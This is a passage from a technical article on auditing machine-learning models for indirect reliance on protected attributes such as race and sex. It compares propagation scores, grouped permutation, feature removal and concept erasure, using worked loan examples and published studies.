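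| Model | Measure of change | Systemic share of sex and marital status | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | Squared | 1.37% | 3.10% | −1.73 points |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Absolute | 3.17% | 5.05% | −1.88 points |
| Sparse model without the attribute | Squared | 0.01% | 0% | 0.01 points |
| Sparse model without the attribute | Absolute | 0.36% | 0% | 0.36 points |

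This is the negative indirect part that Dorador interprets as "decoupling". That may be right, but as in the loan example, a feature can lose share even when propagation increases its effect. With squared changes, the attribute's share fell to 44% of its direct value, so its raw score rose if propagation increased the total for all features more than 2.3-fold. With absolute changes, the total would only have to grow 1.6-fold.

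### Exclusion or sparsity

Dorador calls the result for the sparse model "effective safeguarding by exclusion" and concludes that the model does not meaningfully rely on sex or marital status. However, the penalty was so strong that the sparse model kept only 2.2 features on average, which left about two possible proxies for sex or marital status. The sparse Boston model, in contrast, kept most of its features.

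Dorador compares a model that has 20 features, including the attribute, with one that has about two features and lacks it. Because the models differ in both respects, the comparison cannot show which difference lowered the score. The strong penalty might well have given the attribute a weight of zero even if Dorador had not excluded it. An auditor could test exclusion by removing only the sex and marital status column, fitting the ordinary logistic regression to the other 19 features, and calculating that model's score. If it were also near zero, exclusion would be enough to bring the score down for this dataset.

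The penalty also makes the sparse model noticeably worse at separating high-risk borrowers from low-risk ones. A lender that wanted the larger model's accuracy could not assume that leaving out the attribute would work as well in that model.

### A column that does not record sex

A more basic problem is that nobody can recover sex from the German column. The original documentation from the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists one code for women who are divorced, separated or married, another for single women, and three for men of different marital status. But *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that this documentation contains coding errors, and that many fairness studies continued to extract sex from the column after a corrected version appeared in 2019. In that version, UCI's *South German Credit*, single men and women who are not single share a code.

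A systemic score near zero for this column is therefore weak evidence about the model's reliance on sex, even if the method works well. If single men and married women share a code, a feature that differs between them may be uncorrelated with the code.

Turning the categories into numbers adds to the difficulty. Dorador's ordinary model has 20 weights for 20 features, so each categorical feature was presumably a single column of numbers. Correlation treats the numbers in such a column as ordered, but the categories of sex and marital status have no natural order. Numbering them in a different order would change the correlations and therefore the systemic score.

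The coding error also affects the measured gap in default rates between women and men. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) uses the older interpretation of the codes and counts 109 defaults among 310 women and 191 among 690 men. The default rates are 35.2% and 27.7%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 6.3 points. Under the corrected codes, the first group contains both women and single men, and the second contains everyone else. An auditor could still compare the sparse model's predictions for these two groups to see how much of the 7.5-point gap its two or so features reproduce.

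### No margin of error and no known answer

In both studies, Dorador gives margins of error for the models' accuracy and for the direct scores, based on ten different splits of the data, but reports every systemic score as a single number, even though a different sample of applicants would change those scores.

The paper also doesn't say whether the systemic scores are averages over the ten splits. A single test set from the Boston data has 238 applicants, about 34 of them black, so the margin of error on the gap in debt-to-income ratios is about 4 points, twice the gap itself. The cut-off for correlations would also rise from about 0.05 with all the rows to about 0.17, which could remove the important link between race and housing costs. Housing costs average 27% of income for black applicants and 25% for white applicants. If their standard deviation is about 10 points, their correlation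 with race is around 0.07, above the lower cut-off but below the higher one. Housing costs are probably one of the model's best predictors, since they are normally part of total debt payments and, as Munnell and colleagues observe, the two ratios tend to move together.

Dorador could compare the direct scores with the weights of the linear models, but had no such benchmark for the systemic scores. The case studies also report systemic scores only for linear and logistic models, although Dorador fitted random forests to both datasets and considers importance scores most useful for black-box models.

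Outsiders could fill some of these gaps, because both datasets are public and, according to PyPI, the package's limits on table size don't apply to the importance methods. Repeating each audit on many random resamples of the applicants would give a margin of error. Shuffling the race labels before the audit would show what score the method gives to an attribute with no real connection to the other features. An auditor could also test the method against a known answer by adding an artificial attribute to the Boston table, choosing how strongly it correlates with each feature, and comparing its systemic score with the group gap those correlations imply.

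## Shuffling correlated features as a group

Dorador's propagation rule requires a formula for how far income moves when home value or race changes. An auditor can avoid needing this formula by shuffling correlated features together. The auditor picks a set of columns and shuffles the values in each column in the same order, so that each applicant receives another applicant's income and home value as a pair, while the other columns stay as they are. The *group importance* of the set is the resulting change in the fitted model's predictions or accuracy.

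Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014) defined this score for random forests in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data*. Shuffling all the group's columns in the same order preserves the correlations within the group and breaks only its links to the outcome and to the other features. This removes some of the impossible rows that single-feature shuffling creates. For the lender who adds a bonus when income and home value are far apart, shuffling income alone triggered the bonus in about 18% of rows, while shuffling the two together triggers it in 3 in 1,000, the same rate as among real applicants. Impossible rows can still arise when the group correlates with features outside it.

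A second form of group importance extends LOCO to a set of columns. The analyst trains a new model without those columns and measures how much predictive power is lost. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) call this "leave-one-group-out" importance in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*.

### Joint scores and sums of single scores

Shuffling correlated features together can give a higher or lower score than shuffling each one separately and adding up the scores. In the loan example with many applicants, income and home value have a correlation of 0.8 and score 2 each, for a total of 4, but shuffling them together gives 7.2. If the lender's formula were income minus home value, each feature would still score 2 separately, but the joint score would be 0.8.

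| Formula | Sum of single scores | Both shuffled, in different orders | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income + home value | 4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Income − home value | 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The difference comes from the covariance between the two changes. If shuffling changes income by d₁ and home value by d₂, the score changes by d₁ + d₂, and its square is d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂. The first two terms average 2 each. Because both new values come from the same person, large rises in income tend to come with large rises in home value, and d₁d₂ averages 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The last term adds 3.2 to the 4 from the first two. When the formula subtracts home value, 3.2 is subtracted instead. Shuffling the two columns in different orders halves the last term, because the new income and the new home value then belong to unrelated people.

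Gregorutti and colleagues proved that in any model that adds a group's contribution to that of the other features, the group's importance is twice the variance of its joint contribution. Here, that is 2 × 3.6 = 7.2. The group's importance equals the sum of its features' individual scores if those features are independent and their effects add up. Independence alone is not enough, because if a model multiplies two independent standardised features, each scores 2 when shuffled alone, but the pair also scores 2 rather than 4.

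In an additive formula, a joint score above the sum of the single scores comes entirely from squaring the changes, and doesn't show that the features reinforce each other. Each applicant's joint change is the sum of the two single changes, so its absolute size cannot exceed the sum of their absolute sizes. If the loan data follow bell curves, the average absolute change is 1.13 points for each feature alone and 2.14 for the pair, slightly below the sum of 2.26.

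### Dropping a group and retraining

Retraining gives a different result on the same data. In the loan example, LOCO gave income and home value scores of 0.36 each. If they are the only columns, dropping both increases the squared error by 3.6, five times the sum of their individual scores.

Au and colleagues used a simulation to show how much the two forms can differ. The data had 1,000 rows and three groups of ten features. The second group was a near copy of the first, and the third was almost unrelated to both. The outcome was twice the signal behind the first group, plus the signal behind the third, plus a little noise. They trained a support vector machine, a flexible black-box model, and averaged the results over ten splits of the data.

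| Group | Importance when shuffled | Importance when dropped |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.64 | −0.01 |
| Second (near copy of the first) | 2.57 | 0.00 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.01 |

The fitted model relies on both copies, but a new model could do without either one. Au and colleagues recommend retraining when groups correlate with each other, because shuffling can then mislead. That is sensible for someone deciding which data to buy, but an auditor who followed this advice would conclude that neither of the first two groups matters, although the model in use depends heavily on both.

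Nakamura and Shiraishi (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests*, note that under the retraining definition, a group of features never scores lower than a smaller group inside it, because removing information cannot improve the best possible prediction. Shuffling features in a fitted model can give the larger group a lower score. In the formula that subtracts home value from income, for example, income scores 2 alone, but the two features shuffled together score 0.8.

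Recent theory has focused on the retraining form. Nakamura and Shiraishi study forests that predict a quantile of the outcome, such as the loss that only one borrower in ten will exceed, and that train each tree on a random subsample of the rows. They prove that the usual confidence intervals for a set's importance fail when the subsample grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rows. Analysts often prefer large subsamples because they make predictions more accurate, so the margins of error may be least trustworthy for the most accurate forests. The paper derives a formula for the bias, which could in principle be used to correct it.

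In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) present an alternative to retraining for neural networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as default. Instead of training a new network for every set of features, they fit a penalised logistic regression to quantities derived from the original network. They report that this is faster than retraining and prove that the error shrinks quickly enough for the standard significance tests to apply. Neither paper helps an auditor who can only query a lender's model, because both measure how well the data could predict the outcome without the features.

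### Why wide tables need groups

Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) argue in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* that conditional scores for single features, which shrink as correlations rise, become unreliable in tables with hundreds of columns. Correlations above 0.8 already cause difficulty, at least for linear models. *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (2024), which concerns how much patients' responses to a treatment differ, leaves out much larger tables for the same reason and suggests grouping as a way to handle them.

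Under ordinary shuffling, the scores of individual features also shrink as a correlated group grows, but the group's score does not. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated groups of up to 16 features, where every feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome and with each of the others. By their formula, the group's importance rises from 1.62 for one feature to 1.79 for all 16, while the sum of the individual scores falls from 1.62 to 0.12. The random forests they trained, on 1,000 rows in each of 500 repetitions, showed the same pattern.

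Chamma and colleagues combine grouping with conditional permutation. Their method predicts the group's columns from all the other columns, shuffles the prediction errors together, and adds them back to the predictions. This preserves the group's relationship with the other columns. In the loan example, the protected attribute A has a correlation of 0.5 with income and 0.4 with home value. Shuffling income and home value this way gives 5.58 instead of 7.2.

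They tested the method on simulated tables of 1,000 rows and 50 features, in ten groups of five. Features within a group had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation between groups ranged from 0 to 0.8. Only five groups contained a feature that affected the outcome. Over 100 runs with a neural network, plain and conditional group shuffling both ranked the groups well. But when the groups correlated strongly with each other, plain shuffling flagged irrelevant groups more often than the 5% its significance test allowed, while conditional shuffling stayed within that limit. As with single features, the model may still rely on a group that is wrongly flagged as affecting the outcome.

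Chamma and colleagues also predicted the ages of 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers from groups of brain-imaging and social variables. Most of the brain groups were important, as expected, but so were lifestyle and education, even after accounting for the brain data. The model still predicted age to within 2.9 years on average without the groups that failed the significance test. This is indirect support for the test's choice of groups, since nobody knows which groups truly matter.

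### How the choice of groups changes the answer

Some groups follow from the subject matter. If a lender records region as a set of yes-or-no columns, shuffling one of them alone can put an applicant in two regions or none. Gregorutti and colleagues grouped columns for a similar reason when they studied 1,868 flights to find causes of long landings. They had 23 measurements, such as airspeed and angle of attack, for each of the 512 seconds before touchdown. Converting these curves into numbers gave 11,776 columns, and a single column means little to a pilot. Shuffling all the columns of a measurement together gave one score per measurement, and a forest using only the top five measurements predicted almost as well as the best forest.

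If no such groups exist, an analyst can cluster features by correlation. *Hierarchical clustering* starts with each feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one remains. The merges form a tree, and the analyst can score the groups at one or more of its levels. Chamma and colleagues warn that clusters may mix unrelated kinds of variables, which makes them hard to interpret, and that groups chosen in advance also work poorly if the important features are scattered across all of them.

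The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the lender's formula is income plus home value minus mortgage debt, all standardised. The correlation between income and home value is still 0.8, while mortgage debt has a correlation of 0.5 with income and 0.7 with home value. Each feature scores 2 when shuffled alone.

| Grouping | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| By subject matter | Income: 2 | Home value and mortgage debt: 1.2 |
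| By highest correlation | Income and home value: 7.2 | Mortgage debt: 2 |
| Everything together | All three: 4.4 | – |

An analyst who groups features by subject, putting home value with mortgage debt, concludes that housing matters less than income, while one who groups by correlation, putting home value with income, finds it in the group that matters most by far. Both conclusions are correct for the same formula, because home value and mortgage debt partly offset each other, and shuffling them together keeps that offset while shuffling home value with income destroys it. The scores also aren't shares of a whole, since income and home value together score higher than all three features do.

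Splitting near copies between groups brings back the problem that grouping is meant to solve. In another simulation by Gregorutti and colleagues, the two strongest predictors each had ten noisy copies, and each of these 22 variables formed its own group. All 22 scored much lower than two weaker predictors that had no copies. The same applies to the two near copies in Au and colleagues' simulation. If the model learned the true relationship, merging them would give a score of about 8, compared with about 2 for the third group.

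Larger groups tend to score higher. Gregorutti and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the number of features in the group, so that the smaller of two equally important groups ranks higher. Au and colleagues show that this can mislead. In their example, one group had six features, two of which mattered, and another had two features, one of which mattered, and all three useful features had equal effects. The first group was about twice as important, but dividing by size ranked it second. The correction suits someone who wants a short list of predictors. An auditor has less reason to use it, because a group's effect on applicants does not shrink when the lender adds features that have no effect.

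### Features that matter only together

For yes-or-no decisions, scoring features one at a time can completely miss a model's reliance on them. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only people who are both old and well paid. For a young person on a low income, changing only the age or only the income never changes the decision, but changing both can.

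The *set influence* of a group of inputs is the change in a quantity of interest when all the inputs in the group take new values drawn from their joint distribution. The quantity can be one person's outcome, a group's acceptance rate, or the gap between two groups. Suppose a lender accepts only applicants whose income and home value are both above average. For an applicant below average on both, each feature alone has no influence, but replacing both with those of a random applicant leads to acceptance 40% of the time. Drawing the two values from different people would lower this to 25%, so both must come from the same person to preserve their correlation.

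The problem is common in practice. Datta and colleagues trained an income classifier on the Adult dataset and found that no single feature had any influence on the outcome for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined.

Datta and colleagues divide a set's influence among its members using the *Shapley value*. Each feature's share is the average change in the set's influence when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Applied to the joint scores in the loan example, this gives income and home value 3.6 each, since each adds 2 when it comes first and 5.2 when it comes second. The protected attribute A still gets 0. The Shapley effects from sensitivity analysis also use the Shapley value, but they gave A 7.7% because they start from how much of the model's output a set of features can predict, and A does predict some of it.

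### Whether a group score exposes a proxy

An auditor cannot detect proxies by shuffling the protected attribute together with the features that correlate with it. In the loan example, shuffling A, income and home value together gives 7.2, the same score as shuffling income and home value alone. The score would also be 7.2 if A had no correlation with either feature. It shows that the lender's formula relies on the group, but not how much of that reliance concerns A. Dividing by group size is worse, since including A lowers the score from 3.6 to 2.4.

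Retraining does give a different result when A is also dropped, but the reason has little to do with proxies in the lender's formula. If the analyst drops income and home value but keeps A, the squared error rises by 2.79. If the analyst drops A as well, the increase is 3.6. The difference of 0.81 is how much A could reduce a new model's error in predicting repayment without the other two features.

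Adler and colleagues object to joint removal as a test for indirect influence. Removing race and postcode together shows their combined influence, but it also destroys any information postcode carries about the task independently of race. Nor does it show whether race acts through features outside the group.

Both parts of the objection hold in the loan example. Shuffling A and income together gives an importance score of 2. A predicts a quarter of income's variance (0.5²), so only 0.5 of that score comes from the part of income that A predicts, and the other 1.5 would remain if A did not exist. Home value also still carries information about A into the lender's score. Adding home value to the group solves the second problem but not the first. The importance score becomes 7.2, of which 1.62 comes from the part that A predicts and 5.58 is unrelated to A.

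The 5.58 is the conditional group score from Chamma and colleagues' method, which leaves the part that A predicts in place. Subtracting it from the plain group score gives 1.62, which is A's raw systemic score. This subtraction gives the systemic score provided the model is linear and the features are jointly Gaussian. Adler and colleagues instead remove the attribute's traces from the other columns and keep the rest of the information in those columns.

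They also tested an earlier method, by Henelius and colleagues, that looks for groups of features with joint influence. Three columns of their synthetic data contained the same information in different forms, and the decision tree used only the first. The earlier method detected the tree's reliance on that column and gave the other two no influence. This is correct for direct reliance, but it would not help an auditor looking for stand-ins.

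With Datta and colleagues' framework, the auditor can test this more directly by measuring how shuffling changes the group gap instead of individual predictions. With two groups of equal size, the gap in the loan example is 1.8 points. Shuffling income lowers it to 0.8, shuffling home value lowers it to 1.0, and shuffling both features removes it. The parts of income and home value that are unrelated to A do not affect the gap, so they do not inflate the result.

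On the Adult data, Datta and colleagues found that marital status had more influence on the gap between men and women than sex did. Shuffling a correlated feature can widen a gap instead of narrowing it. In a model that predicted arrests from a survey of young Americans, drug history correlated with race, but shuffling it widened the gap between racial groups because the model's use of drug history had been keeping the gap smaller.

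Adler and colleagues criticise another ranking from the same paper, which orders features by their influence on individual outcomes. It placed marital status first, relationship third and sex ninth, although marital status and relationship are both proxies for sex. Relationship's score was also less than half that of marital status. The ranking does not show the influence that these features share.

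### Reliance spread over many features

Group scores are most useful in an audit when a model relies a little on each of many correlated features. Suppose a lender's formula gives income a weight of 1 and each of 50 categories of online shopping a weight of 0.1. The categories have a correlation of 0.3 with one another and none with income. When features are scored singly, income scores 2 and each category 0.02, so an auditor who reads only the top of the ranking would ignore all 50 categories. Their single scores add up to only 1.

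Shuffling the categories as a group gives them an importance of 15.7, almost eight times that of income. The total is large because there are 1,225 pairs of categories, and each contributes a little to the covariance. Shopping history therefore accounts for most of the differences between applicants' scores.

Whether this matters for fairness depends on how the categories relate to the protected attribute. If there are two equally large groups, and each category has a correlation of 0.1 with membership of one of them while income has no correlation with it, the formula produces a gap of 1 point between the groups. Shuffling one category narrows the gap by 0.02 points, which sampling error could easily hide, while shuffling all 50 removes it. Because the formula is linear, the auditor could also add up the 50 small reductions, but this doesn't work for a model that applies a cut-off, where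 changing one category may leave nearly every decision the same.

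## Removing every trace of a feature from the data

Adler and colleagues remove only the information about race from each column instead of shuffling the whole column. Their method makes the smallest changes to the other features that prevent anyone from predicting race from them, then runs the unchanged model on the altered table. They call the resulting fall in accuracy the *indirect influence* of race, although it also includes any direct use the model makes of race.

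### When a feature counts as removed

Suppose 90 of 100 applicants belong to group A and 10 to group B. Someone who guesses "A" for everyone is wrong only 10% of the time, despite knowing nothing about the applicants. The *balanced error rate* corrects for this by averaging the error rates of the two groups. Guessing "A" every time has an error rate of 0% in group A and 100% in group B, so its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as for tossing a coin.

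Adler and colleagues say the auditor has removed race when every possible way of predicting it from the other columns has a balanced error rate above a chosen threshold. They suggest a threshold above 50% for two groups, but no table could meet it, because guessing the same group for everyone always gives a balanced error rate of exactly 50%. The threshold therefore has to be slightly below 50%.

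### Moving the groups to a common distribution

An auditor can't try every way of predicting race, so the method aims to give all racial groups the same distribution of each feature. For income, it works as follows:

1. Sort the incomes within each group.
2. At each rank, take the median of the groups' incomes. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give each applicant the median income for their rank within their own group.
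4. Do the same for each of the other features, one at a time.

Among the four applicants, the lower incomes in the two groups are 1 and 3, so both become 2. The higher incomes, 2 and 4, both become 3.

| Applicant | Racial group | Income | Home value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| 2 | B | 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 5 |
| 3 | A | 3 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 7 → 5 |
| 4 | A | 4 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 7 → 5 |

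The 4-point gap between the groups disappears, and the squared error rises from 1 to 5. The order of incomes within each group stays the same. The median also keeps the changes small, since no other common distribution gives a lower sum of the average distances that values move in each group.

Categorical features, such as type of job, have no ranks, so the method takes the median share of each category across the groups and reassigns as few people as possible to match those medians. If the audited feature is numeric, such as age, the method first divides it into intervals and treats each interval as a group.

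### Partial removal and consistency

The auditor can also move the groups part of the way towards the common distribution. Adler and colleagues did this in steps of 0.1, from the original table to full removal, and plotted the model's accuracy at each step. They call the method *gradient feature auditing*.

Accuracy did not always fall steadily as features were removed. In a neural network trained on the Adult income data, partly removing some features raised accuracy. On the German credit data, the ranking of features was so noisy that it looked arbitrary. Adler and colleagues suggest that a poor model has little accuracy to lose, and that an overfitted one can respond erratically to any change in its inputs.

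Their alternative is *consistency*, the share of predictions that match the model's own predictions on the original table. It starts at 100% however poor the model is and, like changed predictions, doesn't depend on the true outcomes. On the German data, consistency fell smoothly, and the same three features ranked highest for a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network: credit amount, checking account status and number of existing credits.

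### Tests with known copies

Adler and colleagues' synthetic data has 6,000 rows, the first half in one class and the second half in the other. Three columns contain the same information: the row number, twice the row number and the negative of the row number. The table also contains a random number and a constant. The decision tree used only the row number, which it compared with 3,001.

They compared their method with an earlier one by Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues (2014), who shuffled features and recorded the share of predictions that stayed the same in *A Peek Into the Black Box*. The table shows this share for both methods, and a lower share means the feature has more influence.

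| Feature | Tree, Henelius and colleagues | Tree, Adler and colleagues | Support vector machine, Henelius and colleagues | Support vector machine, Adler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row number | 50% | 50% | 87% | 50% |
| Twice the row number | 100% | 53% | 87% | 50% |
| Negative row number | 100% | 53% | 88% | 50% |
| Random number | 100% | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

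The tree never used the copies, but removing either one cut its accuracy to about half because this also removed the information in the row number. The support vector machine seems to have relied on all three columns. Shuffling one did little damage because the other two still contained the same information, while removing one took that information out of all three.

Adler and colleagues say the random number had a small effect because it identifies each row, so an overfitted model could have learned from it. That can't explain the tree's result, because the tree used only the row number. Chance is a more likely cause. If the random numbers are evenly spread, the paper's binning rule puts the 2,000 test rows into about a dozen bins. The median row number differs slightly between bins by chance, and removing these differences would move about 3% of rows across the tree's cut-off. An influence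 of a few percentage points may therefore be due to chance.

The Adult data include education twice, once in words and once in numbers. Removing either lowered a decision tree's consistency to 65%, while Henelius and colleagues' earlier method gave the two different scores, 98% and 92%. Marital status and relationship, which overlap heavily, also had similar scores, 82% and 84%, compared with 87% and 99% under the earlier method.

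Other results on the same data are harder to explain. Removing the census weight, which is the number of people each record represents, changed 17% of the tree's predictions, more than removing sex (13%) or race (8%), although shuffling it changed only 1%. Removing capital gains changed 44%, the most of any feature, although the other columns barely predict capital gains. This may be partly because the median counts every bin equally. Most people have no capital gains and share one bin, while the few who have some are spread over many, so removal may give everyone gains typical only of a small minority. Before drawing conclusions about race, an auditor should check how much influence the method assigns to a column known to be irrelevant.

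### The recidivism audit

Adler and colleagues also examined COMPAS, using records that the news organisation ProPublica collected in Broward County, Florida. The records covered 6,172 people and ten features, including race, age and number of prior offences. They could not query COMPAS itself, so they trained a decision tree and a support vector machine to predict its label of low, medium or high risk. Each model matched the COMPAS label about 63% of the time.

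Removing race lowered the tree's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the support vector machine's by 6. These two stand-ins for COMPAS were equally accurate but relied on race to very different degrees, so neither drop measures how much COMPAS relied on race. Both models also had race as an input, so the drops combine its direct and indirect influence. Adler and colleagues present the audit as a demonstration of the technique, not as a finding about how COMPAS works.

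They then looked at where the influence came from. A rule-learning program described the COMPAS labels with 69 rules, such as "low risk if the person is at least 50, has at most three prior offences and is not African-American", with exceptions for certain charges. Race appeared in 36 of them. For each rule, they looked for a version that had less racial influence but worked almost as well, by replacing features with copies from which they had removed the influence of race. Only 18 of the resulting rules still mentioned race, but 50 retained some racial influence. Counting the rules that mention race would therefore have been misleading, because half of those rules did not need it and many others depended on features that carried information about it.

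The conference version of the paper used different data, covering 38,624 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994. Adler and colleagues found that all three types of model had the same top three features: prior arrests, age at release and time served. This kind of agreement, which was missing in the COMPAS audit, makes a result from stand-in models more credible.

### Removal compared with propagation

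In the loan example with many applicants, the results of removal and propagation differ only by a factor of two. Given A's correlations with the two features, its linear trace is 0.5A in income and 0.4A in home value. Subtracting both changes the lender's score by 0.9A. A has variance 1, so the mean squared change is 0.9², or 0.81. This is half of A's raw systemic score of 1.62, because removal replaces each applicant's A with the average, while propagation replaces it with another applicant's A, which also varies.

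Adebayo and Kagal (2016), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, proposed this subtraction as an audit. Their formula uses a regression slope, so it avoids the units problem in Dorador's rule. They applied it to a European bank's credit limits for 400,000 customers and found little dependence on gender, but they had no known answer to check this result against.

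Like propagation, removal misses effects that cancel, as in the formula that subtracts debt from income. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar case in models from which the researchers had deleted a feature. Opposite effects through other features nearly cancelled, but a small change in the population could stop them from cancelling.

The two approaches' results differ when a group is small. The median counts each group once, so with two groups that differ only in their averages, everyone's score moves by half the gap. With a gap of 1.8 points, the mean squared change is 0.81 whatever the group sizes, whereas the raw systemic score falls as the smaller group shrinks. Adler and colleagues' method is therefore less likely to overlook a small minority. However, a very small group gives a rough estimate of its own distribution, and that estimate determines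 how far everyone else's scores move.

They also differ when dependence is not linear. Propagation gave zero for the two groups with the same average score but standard deviations of 2 and 1. If the score comes from a single feature, the median distribution gives both groups a standard deviation of 1.5. The lender with a cut-off at 2 would then accept 9.1% of each group, instead of 15.9% and 2.3%, so the audit detects the difference. The same applies to features that reveal a group only within a narrow range. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up a fifth of all records but 78% of those in the most revealing tenth of the feature's range. The correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02, so propagation would hardly have moved the feature.

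Adler and colleagues' method also keeps yes-or-no features at yes or no. When 70% of group A and 30% of group B own their homes, the method makes ownership 50% in both by changing a fifth of group A's applicants from owners to non-owners and a fifth of group B's from non-owners to owners. A decision tree that splits on ownership then gives those applicants different predictions, whereas propagation produced fractional ownership values and left every prediction the same. The method picks the applicants arbitrarily, so the result can vary if the effect of ownership depends on their other features.

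### Information held in combinations of features

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee to remove all of a feature's influence, because they alter the other features one at a time. Suppose income and home value each follow the same bell curve in both groups, but their correlation is 0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B. Neither feature alone helps predict group membership, so the method changes nothing and measures zero influence. But the sum of the two features has a standard deviation of 1.9 in group A and 0.63 in group B. A lender who accepts applicants with a sum above 2 would accept about 15% of group A and fewer than 0.1% of group B. Propagation would also give zero influence here.

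Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, remove information about race by adjusting the features in sequence. They adjust the first feature for race, the second for race and the adjusted first feature, and so on. In a simulation with 10,000 rows, the second of two features depended on the first more strongly in one group than in the other. Adjusting each feature separately left one group with many more very high predictions, while adjusting them in sequence gave both groups nearly the same distribution of predictions. The method also handles counts and categories, but each step requires a good model of how one feature depends on the others.

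Johndrow and Lum train a new model on the adjusted data. Their method would mislead an auditor who used it on a fixed model, because chaining makes the adjusted features independent of each other as well as of race. In the loan example, it would erase the 0.8 correlation between income and home value even when the audited attribute is unrelated to either. If the chain starts with income, the mean squared change in the lender's score is 0.8, so an irrelevant attribute would appear as influential as A. To avoid this, the auditor would have to match each adjusted home value to those of all applicants with similar adjusted incomes, instead of to the whole column.

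### Separating a feature and putting it back

*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) uses neural networks to remove the feature instead of doing it by hand. An *encoder* compresses an applicant's features into a short code, and a *decoder* reconstructs them from the code and the applicant's race. A third network predicts race from the code, and training penalises the encoder when the prediction is right. If training works, the code holds everything except race. The auditor can then change race, use the decoder to produce matching features, and run the model on them. With this setup, any method for measuring direct importance also measures indirect influence.

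In the loan example, a perfect code would contain income minus 0.5A and home value minus 0.4A, and the decoder would add the two traces back. Shuffling A before decoding gives a mean squared change of 1.62, the raw systemic score. Dorador's propagation rule is therefore a linear version of this approach that needs no training. The neural version can in principle also capture curved relationships and combinations of features.

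Marx and colleagues tested this on a model that adds two independent features, x and y. The table also contained 2x, x², 2y, y² and noise, none of which the model used. With a code designed by hand, all the features based on x or y had equal influence and the noise had none. With a trained code, the pattern was similar but less clean, and the noise had some influence in individual rows.

Marx and colleagues therefore report three errors with each audit: how far the reconstructed features are from the originals, how much this changes the model's predictions, and how well the third network can still predict the audited feature. On the Adult data, they found substantially more influence for sex than with a direct audit. But the code still contained information about some rare categories, so the audit may have missed part of their influence. Adler and colleagues' method gave mostly near-zero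 influences on these data, while those from the new method varied more. This greater variation does not show greater accuracy, because the true influences are unknown, though Marx and colleagues treat it as an advantage.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers study a similar problem in neural networks called *concept erasure*, which means removing an attribute such as gender from the numbers a network uses to represent its input. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that nonlinear predictors can still recover the attribute after linear removal, and calls nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. An audit that subtracts only linear traces of a feature has the same limit. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the attribute gradually and track how much useful information is lost with it.

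Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an encoder and decoder much like those of Marx and colleagues. They prove that, under their assumptions, if the code is independent of the attribute and the reconstruction is perfect, nobody can recover the attribute. Real codes meet these conditions only approximately, so an auditor still has to measure the error.

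Unlike removal, some recent audits require the auditor to list the features that matter, which avoids the search for hidden traces. *CAFÉ* (2025) tests whether a model still depends on a feature, either directly or through other features that the auditor has declared it affects. It needs only one pair of queries per test case to detect influence. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) neutralises a list of proxies and checks whether each applicant's outcome changes. Every flagged decision comes with a concrete example of the change, but the audit misses any proxy that isn't on the list.

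All these audits require access to the model. In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) instead consider an auditor who has only the features and a finished ranking of people. They remove the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the task-related features explain, then test whether the remainders are related, including nonlinearly. They also test whether the attribute and the ranking are related at all.

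In the loan example, income and home value fully determine the ranking, so the first test should find no relationship, while the second finds one. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this combination as indirect influence. If the auditor accepted only home value as task-related, income would still link A to the ranking, and the same lender would appear to discriminate directly.

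## Can a feature the model never reads be important?

Dorador's propagation rule, FIRM and the removal audits can all give a positive score to a feature that the model does not use. Some researchers consider such a score a mistake, while others consider it the reason to do the audit. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this the "indirect influence" debate in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

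### The argument for zero

The argument for giving an unread feature zero importance is that a score for a fitted model should describe that model. Kumar and colleagues point out that one could rewrite a model without its unused input and get the same prediction for everyone. Whether the auditor's table includes that column therefore makes no difference to the model. If the column gets a positive score because it correlates with other columns, the score seems to describe the data instead of the model.

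Statisticians who study linear regression call this requirement the *exclusion property*: a feature with zero weight should have zero importance. Zhu and Apley compare scores that pick up the effects of correlated features to omitted variable bias, in which a regression leaves out a relevant variable and credits its effect to the correlated variables that remain.

A positive score can also lead to bad advice. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, defend positive scores in fairness audits but concede that it would be wrong to tell a loan applicant to change a feature that the lender's formula does not use.

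### The argument for a positive score

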